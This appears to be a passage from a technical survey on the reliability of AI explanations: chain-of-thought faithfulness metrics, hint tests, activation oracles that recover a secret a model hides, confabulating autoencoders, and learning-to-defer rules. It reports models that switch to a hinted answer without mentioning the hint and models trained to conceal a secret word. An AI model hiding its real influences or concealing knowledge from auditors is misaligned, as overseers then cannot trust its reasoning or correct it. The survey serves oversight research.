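The judge is therefore weakest on wrong answers, where it is most needed. Most of the unfaithful chains come with wrong answers, and a developer who wants to find the cause of a mistake can be sent to the wrong place by a chain that doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Whether a wrong answer came with a faithful chain may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to accept the answer.

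All four base models are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026, whose reasoning may be harder to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in its new model GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Why removing steps can point the wrong way

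The step-removal metric deletes each step in turn and measures how far the probability of the model's answer moves. For a chain of T steps with answer a, the score is

(1/T) Σ | P(a | full chain) − P(a | chain without step i) |

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of .95 after reading a full four-step chain. If deleting each step in turn leaves probabilities of .94, .93, .95 and .90, the probability falls by an average of .02. If the deletions instead leave .60, .45, .70 and .55, it falls by an average of .375. Researchers usually consider the second chain more faithful because the answer depends more on its steps.

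Measured against the human labels, the metric as originally defined did worse than chance. Its AUROC was .349, so the unfaithful chain had the higher score in about two out of three pairs. The AUROC was lowest on right answers (.333) and close to chance on wrong ones (.470). Chains that were both faithful and right had an average score of .230, compared with .371 to .405 for the other three groups. Angdembay and colleagues reversed the metric after seeing this pattern, and the table above uses the reversed version.

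Their explanation is that a model that can solve a problem can fill in a missing step and still get the answer, so its score is low. A model that could not have worked out the answer, and wrote a chain to support it, needs that text to reach the answer again, so its score is high. The film review in the first section had a similar problem, where deleting "awful" changed nothing because "dreadful" was still there. Here, the written step is redundant when the model can work it out itself.

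The metric was also reversed on chains from models that switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, with AUROCs of .389 for Llama and .251 for Qwen. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the faithful chains in that test all came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so their low scores were to be expected.

These results show that deletion scores can't replace human labels when training or testing a detector. They don't show that the metric is wrong and the annotators are right. If "faithful" means that the written steps produced the answer, a chain that the answer depends on is arguably faithful, even if it reads like a rationalization. Angdembay and colleagues cite work in which hints influenced answers through the written chain without appearing in it.

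### What the annotators could not see

The annotators had only the text, so they could not check what the model computed. Even a real contradiction in the text could be a faithful record of a confused computation. The labels therefore depended heavily on how the annotators read each chain, as one published example shows. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, the model traced the word to the Greek for "deep sleep", concluded that it had not stood for any phrase, and chose the correct option. The annotators marked the chain unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation", but the conclusion follows well enough, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation.

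Shen and colleagues report very high agreement between the two annotators, with kappas from .81 to .97. These kappas describe the final labels, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they could not settle, so they don't measure how often two people would agree independently. Between versions, the number of right answers with unfaithful chains fell from 185 to 107 while the total number of chains rose, so at least 78 chains lost that label or left the data. Until July 2026, the documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two columns of AUROCs above.

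The labels may also favor the judge, because its instructions in both studies describe the same signs of unfaithfulness that the annotators looked for, such as steps that justify a predetermined answer. A judge applying similar rules to the same text should agree with the annotators fairly often, even if those rules don't identify how the model reached its answer.

Annotators who could see that an answer was wrong may have been quicker to call its chain unfaithful, despite their instructions, which would exaggerate the link between wrong answers and unfaithful chains. Angdembay and colleagues found the same difference between right and wrong answers using a separate yes-or-no label from the benchmark, but that label matches the first one on 95.7% of chains, so it is hardly an independent check.

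Hidden states might contain information that the text lacks. When Llama's answer was wrong, a probe on its hidden states separated faithful from unfaithful chains with an AUROC of .67. The judge's AUROC on the same kind of chains was .599, and averaging the probe's and judge's scores for each chain raised it to .699. The combined test used only 144 chains, and the probe for Qwen found no reliable difference on wrong answers. The probes were also trained on the annotators' labels, including the mistaken ones.

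*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) also uses hidden states, but gets them by running existing chains of thought through Llama-3.1-8B or a small Qwen model. Other models, such as GPT-4o-mini, wrote many of these chains. For these chains, the hidden states show how Llama or Qwen processes the finished text, which may differ from how the original model reached its answer.

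### Planting a hint

Researchers can get evidence about what caused an answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored the option, and another that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 39.7% to 89.9% of these chains did, depending on the model.

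These rates depend heavily on the classifier. *Lie to Me* cites a 12.9-point spread between three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 influenced cases. The figure comes from Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), which gives these rates of acknowledgment:

| Classifier | All hints | Professor's opinion | Model's supposed earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
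| Search for 38 text patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 67.9% |
| Pattern search, then three language-model judges | 82.6% | 97.3% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 35.5% |

The 74.4% figure for pattern search doesn't match the paper's own breakdown by type of hint, which gives about 82%. This doesn't affect the 12.9-point spread, which is the difference between the other two classifiers.

That spread understates how often the classifiers disagree about individual chains, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. The combined method and Sonnet gave different verdicts on 27% of the chains. They also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B the most faithful of the 12 according to the combined method and seventh according to Sonnet.

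Most of the disagreement is about chains that mention the hint but don't present it as a reason. In Young's example, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then that careful analysis also led to B. Pattern search counts the mention as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet does not, because the model attributes its answer to its own analysis. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's seems better for this test, because the model chose a different answer without the hint, which makes its claim of independent analysis doubtful.

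The choice of text the classifier reads also matters. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93.0% of the reasoning and none of the final responses, so a user who saw only the responses would not have learned about the hints.

A hint test also needs controls, because a model may change its answer for other reasons. Angdembay and colleagues built a set of chains in which a hint seemed to turn a wrong answer into a right one. When they reran Llama on those problems without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so the hint may not have been necessary in many cases. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using hints that suggest wrong answers, and only on questions the model first answers correctly. The questions are open-ended, so the model is less likely to reach the hinted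 answer by guessing.

Even a well-controlled test covers only one known influence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that wrote unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint, for example when they answered "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. A chain that mentions the hint may also omit other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model may use several lines of processing while its chain describes only one. Judging the whole chain faithful or unfaithful also doesn't show which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have reached an answer.

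Planted hints can also supply training data for detectors. Angdembay and colleagues compared hints with a simpler way to produce unfaithful chains, which is to give a model the correct answer and ask it to write a justification. Probes could recognize these instructed justifications in all seven models tested, but the probes for Llama and Qwen showed no significant transfer to the human-labeled chains.

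Probes trained on chains from the hint test did somewhat better. For Llama, they separated faithful from unfaithful chains on wrong answers with an average AUROC of .616 across layers, but did not transfer significantly to right answers. For Qwen, probes trained on hinted mathematics problems did not transfer, while those trained on hinted logic problems reached .553 on wrong answers. Hints therefore seem to be the better source of training data, but the probes are still too weak to judge individual chains.

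## Activation oracles: putting a confidence on descriptions of a model's internal state

A probe on hidden states can predict only the property that its labels define, such as whether a chain of thought is faithful. An activation oracle is a language model that takes a model's hidden states, or activations, as input and can answer many different questions about them in words. The model being inspected is called the target model.

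In one example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the target model plays a guessing game in which it hints at a secret word, "tree", but never says it. The researchers recorded the model's hidden states, inserted them into the oracle and asked for the word, and the oracle named it. An auditor could use such answers to look for knowledge or goals that a model conceals. Each answer is an explanation of the target's internal state, so the trust scores in this section apply to the oracle's answers.

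### Inserting a hidden state

The target model processes a prompt, and the researcher saves its hidden states from one layer, for example at the last ten tokens. The oracle gets a different prompt, which contains the layer number, ten placeholder tokens and a question. At an early layer of the oracle, the software adds the saved vectors to the oracle's own hidden states at the placeholders. If h is a saved vector and r is the oracle's vector at the matching placeholder, the result is

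r′ = r + s ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r, and s sets the strength of the insertion and is normally 1. Suppose r is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h is (0, 20). The direction of h is (0, 1), so the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). An h of (0, 200) would give the same result, because only its direction matters. This keeps the inserted vectors at a scale that the oracle can handle.

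The oracle and the target are usually copies of the same chat model, each with its own small set of added weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a chat model's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the saved hidden states. None of the hidden states came from a model that researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret.

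The training did not teach the oracle to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often answers when it is only guessing. In one version of the guessing game, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An auditor who believed every answer there would usually be wrong, and could not check the answers by asking the target model, because it has learned to hide the word.

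### Twenty secret words

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used the guessing game to compare confidence scores. Each target model had 20 copies, one for each secret word. The researchers combined the 20 words with 100 prompts to the target, such as "Hint me", and three questions to the oracle, such as "What is the secret word in this text?", which gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The four oracles had 8 to 27 billion parameters and were right 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and the method.

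Because the researchers planted the fact, they can label the oracle's explanation right or wrong without judging how plausible it sounds. The target's text never contains the word, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing that text. Without the hidden states, the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

The label still shows only whether the oracle named the planted word, not whether it described the hidden states correctly. If those states represented the idea of a password but contained no information about "moon", the answer "password" would be a fair description but would count as wrong.

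The choice of layer shows that this is a practical concern. For Qwen3.6-27B, hidden states from halfway through the network gave only 6% accuracy, so Torrielli and colleagues used a later layer. For three of the four oracles, they chose the layer by its accuracy on the planted words. An auditor looking for an unknown secret could not do that and might use a layer where the secret is hard to find. Accuracy also varied greatly between words. With Gemma-2-9B, the most common of 20 sampled answers was right 63% of the time for "jump" and never for "wave".

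### Five confidence scores

Torrielli and colleagues compared five scores:

1. The answer probability multiplies the probabilities that the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer. A word made of two tokens with probabilities of .9 and .8 gets .72.
2. Agreement is the share of the most common answer when the oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness.
3. The written number is the oracle's reply when the researchers ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.
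4. Scored labels use the same question, but with five possible replies from "very low" to "very high". The software calculates the probability of each label instead of letting the oracle write one. The score used here is the probability of "very high".
5. Candidate scoring calculates the probability of each of the 20 words as the answer and divides it by their total. The word with the largest share becomes the answer, and its share is the score.

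When the secret word was "blue", Qwen3.6-27B wrote a confidence of 100% after both a right answer and a wrong one. Agreement was 75% (15 of the 20 samples) for the right answer and 10% (2 of 20) for the wrong one.

The table gives the AUROC of each score, with the ECE in parentheses. Agreement is at the default setting for randomness.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
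|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | .840 (.255) | .835 (.131) | .666 (.037) | .905 (.151) |
| Agreement | .829 (.057) | .851 (.147) | .724 (.177) | .887 (.134) |
| Written number | .516 (.582) | .404 (.753) | .500 (.783) | .531 (.562) |
| Scored labels | .812 (.425) | .778 (.069) | .635 (.181) | .813 (.088) |
| Candidate scoring | .940 (.078) | .936 (.080) | .922 (.090) | .959 (.131) |

Written confidence numbers were useless on every oracle. Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B tended to write higher numbers after wrong answers. Using the probabilities the oracle assigned to confidence labels worked much better with the same question. "Very high" was nearly always the most likely label, but its probability was usually higher after right answers, a difference that is lost when the oracle writes only its most likely label.

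Candidate scoring ranked answers best on all four oracles. It also raised accuracy from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B. Among the most confident half of its answers, at least 90% were correct on every oracle.

The gain comes from excluding answers that aren't candidates. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of .50, "password" .15, "moon", which is one of 20 candidates, .20, and the other 19 candidates .05 in total. The oracle will usually write "secret", which is wrong. Candidate scoring compares only the 20 candidates, so "moon" gets the highest score, .20/.25, or .80.

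The wrong answers fit this explanation. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were words like "secret" or "password". For these samples, candidate scoring found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The oracles could therefore detect more in the hidden states than their free-text answers included. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes between what a hidden state represents and what an oracle can put into words.

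No score was best calibrated on all four oracles. The answer probability had the lowest ECE on Gemma-2-9B but a high one on Qwen3-8B. Scored labels were best calibrated on the two largest oracles but had an ECE of .425 on the smallest. Torrielli and colleagues therefore compared the scores by their worst result on any oracle. By that measure, agreement was the best of the scores that work with free text.

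The calibration of agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 0.3, Gemma-2-9B's samples agreed so often, whether right or wrong, that the ECE was .613. At the default of 1.0, it was .177. A fixed temperature of 1.3 would have kept the ECE at or below .125 on all four oracles, but that value could only be identified after seeing the results.

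### Which score suits which auditor

Torrielli and colleagues recommend a score according to what the auditor has:

| Auditor has | Recommended score | Fitted to labeled data? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible answers | Candidate scoring | No |
| No list and no labeled data | Agreement at temperature 1.0 | No |
| No list, but about five labeled secret words | Agreement at a tuned temperature | Yes, the temperature |
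| No list, but more labeled data | Rescaled answer probability, or tuned agreement | Yes, the rescaling curve or the temperature |

The auditor tunes the temperature until average agreement on the labeled words equals the oracle's accuracy on them. Each labeled word requires a copy of the target model with a known secret, and in these experiments each copy supplied 300 samples. For the 27-billion-parameter models, training each copy took about two hours on a graphics processor.

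Tuning the temperature sometimes helped little or not at all. On Gemma-3-27B, tuning on five labeled words lowered the ECE from .135 to .124. On Qwen3-8B, the default temperature was already the best one tested, and tuning made the ECE slightly worse, at .075.

Rescaling the answer probability takes one answer from the oracle instead of 20, but it depends more on the labeled words resembling the real secret. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a logistic curve from scores to correctness and tested it in two ways. In the first, they split the samples at random, so the same secret words appeared in both halves. In the second, they fitted the curve on ten words and tested it on the other ten. The table shows the ECE before and after rescaling.

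| Oracle | Same words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .258 → .018 | .172 → .128 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | .138 → .030 | .142 → .030 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .046 → .026 | .072 → .101 |
| Gemma-3-27B | .152 → .021 | .184 → .040 |

The last column is the better guide to a real audit, where the target model's secret is new. In that column, rescaling worked well on two oracles, helped only a little on Qwen3-8B, and made calibration worse on Gemma-2-9B. These results come from a single split of the 20 words, and another split could give different results.

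Rescaling also gave a useless score a low ECE. With the random split, the ECE of Qwen3-8B's written confidence fell from .579 to .009, because rescaling set the confidence for almost every answer to the oracle's average accuracy.

### Auditing without a list

Someone searching for a hidden goal usually can't list the possibilities in advance, but some questions have only a few possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the scores of the two words. It asks with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favor whichever comes last.

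Candidate scoring always picks a word from the auditor's list, so it can mislead the auditor if the list omits the right word. In the example with "moon", suppose the auditor had left that word out and the next most likely candidate was "gold", with a probability of .02. The candidates still on the list, including "gold", have a total probability of .05, so "gold" would score .02/.05 = .40. The experiments always included the right word, so they don't measure how often this would happen.

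The free-text scores also benefited somewhat from the list. The software took the first of the 20 words to appear in the oracle's output as the answer, or the output's first word if none of the 20 appeared. "The word is moon" and "moon" therefore counted as the same answer. An auditor without the list needs another way to decide when two answers agree, which is harder when the answers are whole sentences.

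Agreement can still help find the few answers most worth checking. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in the guessing game and accepted only those with at least 80% agreement. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of questions got an accepted answer. These figures imply that the filter kept only about two-fifths of the right answers, so a rejected answer is poor evidence that the oracle found nothing.

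With open-ended questions, a vague answer can get high agreement because it fits almost anything. If an oracle gave the answer that the model is "unsure about its calculation" 20 times, the auditor would learn very little from the agreement. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems. A language model classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic.

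### When the oracle repeats a mistake

The 20 samples can agree and still be wrong, because they all come from the same network and the same hidden states. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. They did not measure agreement, but an oracle that repeats the same answers across problems could easily show high agreement.

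Another of their tests used identical snippets of text from two situations, one where the target model had all the information it needed to solve a problem and one where something was missing. The hidden states differed because the earlier text differed, but the oracle gave the same verdict on both versions of a snippet in 53 of 54 cases. It was probably relying on the words of the snippet, which sampling more answers would not reveal.

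The secret-word test mostly avoids that problem, because an oracle that reconstructs the nearby text will be wrong. Torrielli and colleagues found that answers copied from the prompt or the question usually had lower confidence than correct answers. But in a real audit, some of the nearby text may be relevant, so an answer based on it can be correct without showing anything about the hidden states.

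An auditor can check whether an oracle's answer depends on the target model's hidden states by removing them or replacing them with some from a different context. If the answer stays the same, it is weak evidence about the target model, even when agreement is high. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what a Chinese model was concealing about politically sensitive topics. The oracle sometimes revealed more without the hidden states than with them, because it had learned the same facts in its own training.

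Changing the strength of the insertion is a less useful check. Torrielli and colleagues tried five values of the strength s and measured how often the answer stayed the same. On all four oracles, this measure had a lower AUROC than agreement did, and on Gemma-2-9B its AUROC was .495, about chance.

Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, accuracy was 50%, but the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of .83. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this bias explains the poor results that Jakkli and colleagues had on a similar test. It can't be the full explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC of only .60, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. That figure is uncertain, though, because their test had just 20 prompts.

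These confidence results may not apply to newer oracles, because all four oracles in the main comparison were trained with the original recipe. Bauer and colleagues improved that recipe with better questions and hidden states from several layers, but their oracles still often invented details. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives hidden states from every layer of the target model, inserted at the oracle's matching layers.

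### Rewarding a description for rebuilding the hidden state

Researchers can also train a model to describe hidden states without labeled questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models for this. A verbalizer turns a hidden state into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the hidden state from that text alone. If h is the original vector, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, the verbalizer's reward is

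−‖h − ĥ‖²

so a closer match earns more. Both models first train on summaries written by another language model, and then improve together using this reward.

Reconstruction is thus another stand-in for the truth of an explanation, and it requires no human judgment. But it rewards the text as a whole for helping the reconstructor, without testing whether each claim is true or directly rewarding clear writing. A false detail can earn a reward if it helps the reconstructor find the right direction.

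*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and the person's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three invented names. These names may still have helped the reconstructor by indicating the kind of text, although the researchers did not test them separately.

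To measure such confabulation, Lek and colleagues had a language model split each explanation into claims and compare them with the source text. They tested four natural language autoencoders released by Anthropic and retrained three with the same method. For the released autoencoders, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Yet the explanations contained a lot of correct information. A language model that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

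During training, reconstruction improved while unsupported claims and writing defects became more common. In the three retrained models, the correlation between reconstruction quality and a combined index of these problems was between .78 and .96. A developer therefore can't assume that a rising reward means more truthful explanations. The correlation doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

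The explanations also became more informative during training. Lek and colleagues wrote two-choice questions about the source texts that a reader could only guess at without an explanation. Reading an explanation raised the typical probability of the right answer from .50 to between .60 and .67 early in training, and to between .68 and .82 later in training. These probabilities are converted from the reported gains in log-probability.

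The reward can also fail to reflect useful information. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly describes it as horizontal, which rules out two of the four directions. If the reconstructor then outputs "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same output gives equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The verbalizer gets no credit for the explanation because the two remaining directions cancel out.

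Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the explanation and a noisy version of the hidden state. If the noisy version lies between "up" and "right", an explanation saying that the answer is horizontal lets the reconstructor identify it as "right", so the explanation receives a reward. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

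| Target model | Released by Anthropic | Retrained, same method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA lowered the rate of unsupported claims for all three models and kept most of the useful information, but well over half of the claims were still unsupported. Its reward also measures how well an explanation helps predict the hidden state, without checking the claims against the source.

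Lek and colleagues did not test whether explanations with lower reconstruction errors contain fewer false claims. Their training results are a reason to test this before using the error as a trust score, even though it is available without labels. Agreement between repeated descriptions might work better for individual claims. If a verbalizer describes the same hidden state several times, invented names will probably vary while the subject of the passage stays the same. Checking agreement would not catch a false claim that the verbalizer makes every time.

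The source text is also an imperfect standard for an auditor. Lek and colleagues excluded predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation because the source can't confirm them. The text may also omit other true facts about a hidden state. In the guessing game, an explanation that correctly named the secret word would count as unsupported, because the target model never writes that word. A meta-predictor trained on support from the source text could learn to reject the discoveries an auditor most wants. Planted secrets avoid this problem, but they only provide labels for facts researchers already know.

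## Choosing when to accept an explanation and when to hand the case over

After a meta-predictor gives a confidence score for a model's answer, the user still has to decide whether to act on the answer. The right confidence threshold for doing so depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on who or what would handle the case instead.

### The price of an error and the price of a check

Suppose that relying on a wrong output costs 10, in any unit, while a person can check the output for 1 and is always right. If the output is right with probability p, accepting it costs 10(1 − p) on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

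10(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.90.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this cost-based approach to Chow's 1970 paper. Later versions usually set the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of handing a case over to c, so the system accepts when p is above 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, the rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) is to answer "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and hand the case over when it is in between.

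Real checkers make mistakes too. If the person errs 5% of the time, handing over costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the bar drops to 0.85. For an error cost C, a checking cost k and a checker who errs with probability e, the system should accept when

p > 1 − e − k/C

The required confidence never rises above 1 − e, the checker's own accuracy, however large C is. An operator who demanded 99% confidence because errors were very harmful would send this checker cases that the machine was more likely than the checker to get right.

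Because the bar is calculated from costs, the rule needs calibrated scores, not just a good ranking. The ten answers in the first section have inflated scores, all above .90, so the rule would accept every one. The three errors would cost 30, while checking all ten answers would cost 10.

Calibration matters most near the threshold, where an error can put a score on the wrong side. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator who instead sets the threshold from labelled outcomes has to repeat the search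 whenever the costs change.

### When the fallback does worse

In the rule, e is the checker's error rate on the cases the system hands over. These cases are usually harder than average, so the checker's overall accuracy can be misleading.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) tests handing a model's least confident answers to a fallback model. The base model reads a report of a medical trial and says whether the treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or made no significant difference. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained for this task. The fallback, Gemma 4 31B, is much larger but was not trained for it. Handing over the least confident 10% of answers lowered accuracy from 94.09% to 92.94%, or 14 fewer right answers out of 1,218. For another of Li's models, which answers questions about research abstracts,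 the same step raised accuracy from 79.60% to 80.00%, or two more right answers out of 500.

Li also tested a version of the trial-reading model whose training for this task used only articles with permissive licenses. Its results show where the harm comes from. The last column shows what the results would be if the cases to hand over were chosen perfectly.

| Share handed over | Least confident first | Chosen at random | Perfect choice |
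|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.69% | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| 10% | 93.35% | 92.18% | 95.73% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.66% | 95.73% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 91.14% | 95.73% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 90.11% | 95.73% |

Handing the least confident 10% of answers to Gemma gained eight right answers, which may be due to chance, and handing over the next 10% lost 20. On the least confident fifth of the questions, the reported figures imply that the small model was right 74% of the time and Gemma 69%, although Gemma's accuracy on all questions was 87.5%. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. When 30% of answers were handed over, choosing the least confident ones was worse than choosing at random, because a random selection is mostly easy questions that both models get right.

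Gemma was right and the small model wrong on only 37 questions, while the small model was right and Gemma wrong on 100. The trust score identified questions the small model was likely to get wrong, but these were not necessarily ones Gemma got right. A rule that Li trained to choose which cases to hand over did no better than the small model's confidence, and the released model does not hand over any cases.

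The fallback does not need to be good if the system does badly enough on the cases it rejects. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, sorted doctors' notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Their system handed a note over if its confidence was low, if the note's symptoms did not support the category, or if the language looked risky. It accepted 72.3% of the notes and was right on 84.4% of those, compared with 71.5% of all notes. It must therefore have been right on only about 38% of the rejected notes. A competent clinician should easily beat that, but Ali and colleagues did not have clinicians review those notes.

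### Predicting the expert's mistakes as well

A system that estimates both the machine's and the fallback's chance of being right can avoid much of this harm. Researchers call this learning to defer. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the training data contain the expert's answer to each case as well as the true one. The quantity to minimize is the error rate of the whole system:

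P(case accepted and machine wrong) + P(case handed over and expert wrong)

The best rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right. Adding the price of the expert's time gives the earlier cost rule, except that e now varies from case to case.

One way to decide when to hand a case over is to train two meta-predictors, one for the model's errors and one for the expert's, and compare their scores. This may be the only option when the model can't be retrained. Mozannar and Sontag object that, when the model is still in training, this approach misses the chance to fit it to the cases where the expert needs help. For example, if the expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model is too simple to handle both, training it on all the cases may teach it neither group well. Training that accounts for the expert lets the model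 ignore the larger group and learn the smaller one.

Their method adds one more output to the classifier, "hand over", next to the ordinary classes. The loss for each training case is

−log p(true class) − [expert right] × log p(hand over)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert's answer was right and 0 if not. When the expert is wrong, this is ordinary cross-entropy. When the expert is right, the network also earns credit for handing over.

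Suppose a case has a 60% chance of belonging to one class and a 40% chance of belonging to another, and the expert is right on such cases 80% of the time. Ideal training makes the outputs for the two classes and for "hand over" proportional to .6, .4 and .8. Dividing by their sum, 1.8, gives .33, .22 and .44. "Hand over" is the largest, which is correct because the expert is more likely to be right than the machine (80% versus 60%).

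The proof that this loss leads to the best rule assumes a classifier that can represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when the classifier is restricted, training may miss a perfect division of labor even if one exists within the restrictions. This is a problem for the argument for joint training, which was about a classifier with limited capacity.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer by also choosing what extra information the expert sees, if any. The system picks the combination of expert and information with the lowest expected error plus fees. For example, an expert who errs 30% of the time alone but 5% with a patient's earlier scans is a better choice than one who errs 20% of the time either way, if the fee for the scans is less than 0.15 on the same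 scale.

Training such a system is expensive if every case needs every source. Montreuil and colleagues therefore use one reference expert, whose answer without extra information is available for every case. The system learns how often the reference expert errs, and how often each pair of expert and source errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If a pair errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of similar cases, the pair's expected error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The framework could treat an explanation as a source and show it to some experts but not others. The experiments, however, used retrieved passages and additional case data.

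### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they can't modify. CoDoC, from Google and its research lab DeepMind, is a small add-on that decides whether to use such software's result or send the scan to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a preprint of a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

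CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It does not use the scan itself. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

For each score the software gives, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the software does better. Suppose the software calls every scan below .5 healthy, and 20 of 100 scans with scores near .4 show disease. The clinician finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. The clinician therefore makes 13 errors and the software makes 20, so CoDoC hands these scans to the clinician. Near .05, only one scan in 100 shows disease. If the clinician finds it but wrongly flags five others, the software does better, with one error to the clinician's five. This example counts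 missed disease and false alarms equally, but an operator can weight them differently.

When the data include few cases of disease, many thresholds would have worked equally well on past cases. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates, so that each one also draws on cases with similar scores, and hands a case to the clinician when the smoothed estimate favors the clinician.

The table gives sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found), then specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). For the UK and the first US dataset, it shows the setting meant to give fewer false alarms.

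| Test | Clinicians | Software alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, first dataset | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, second dataset | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

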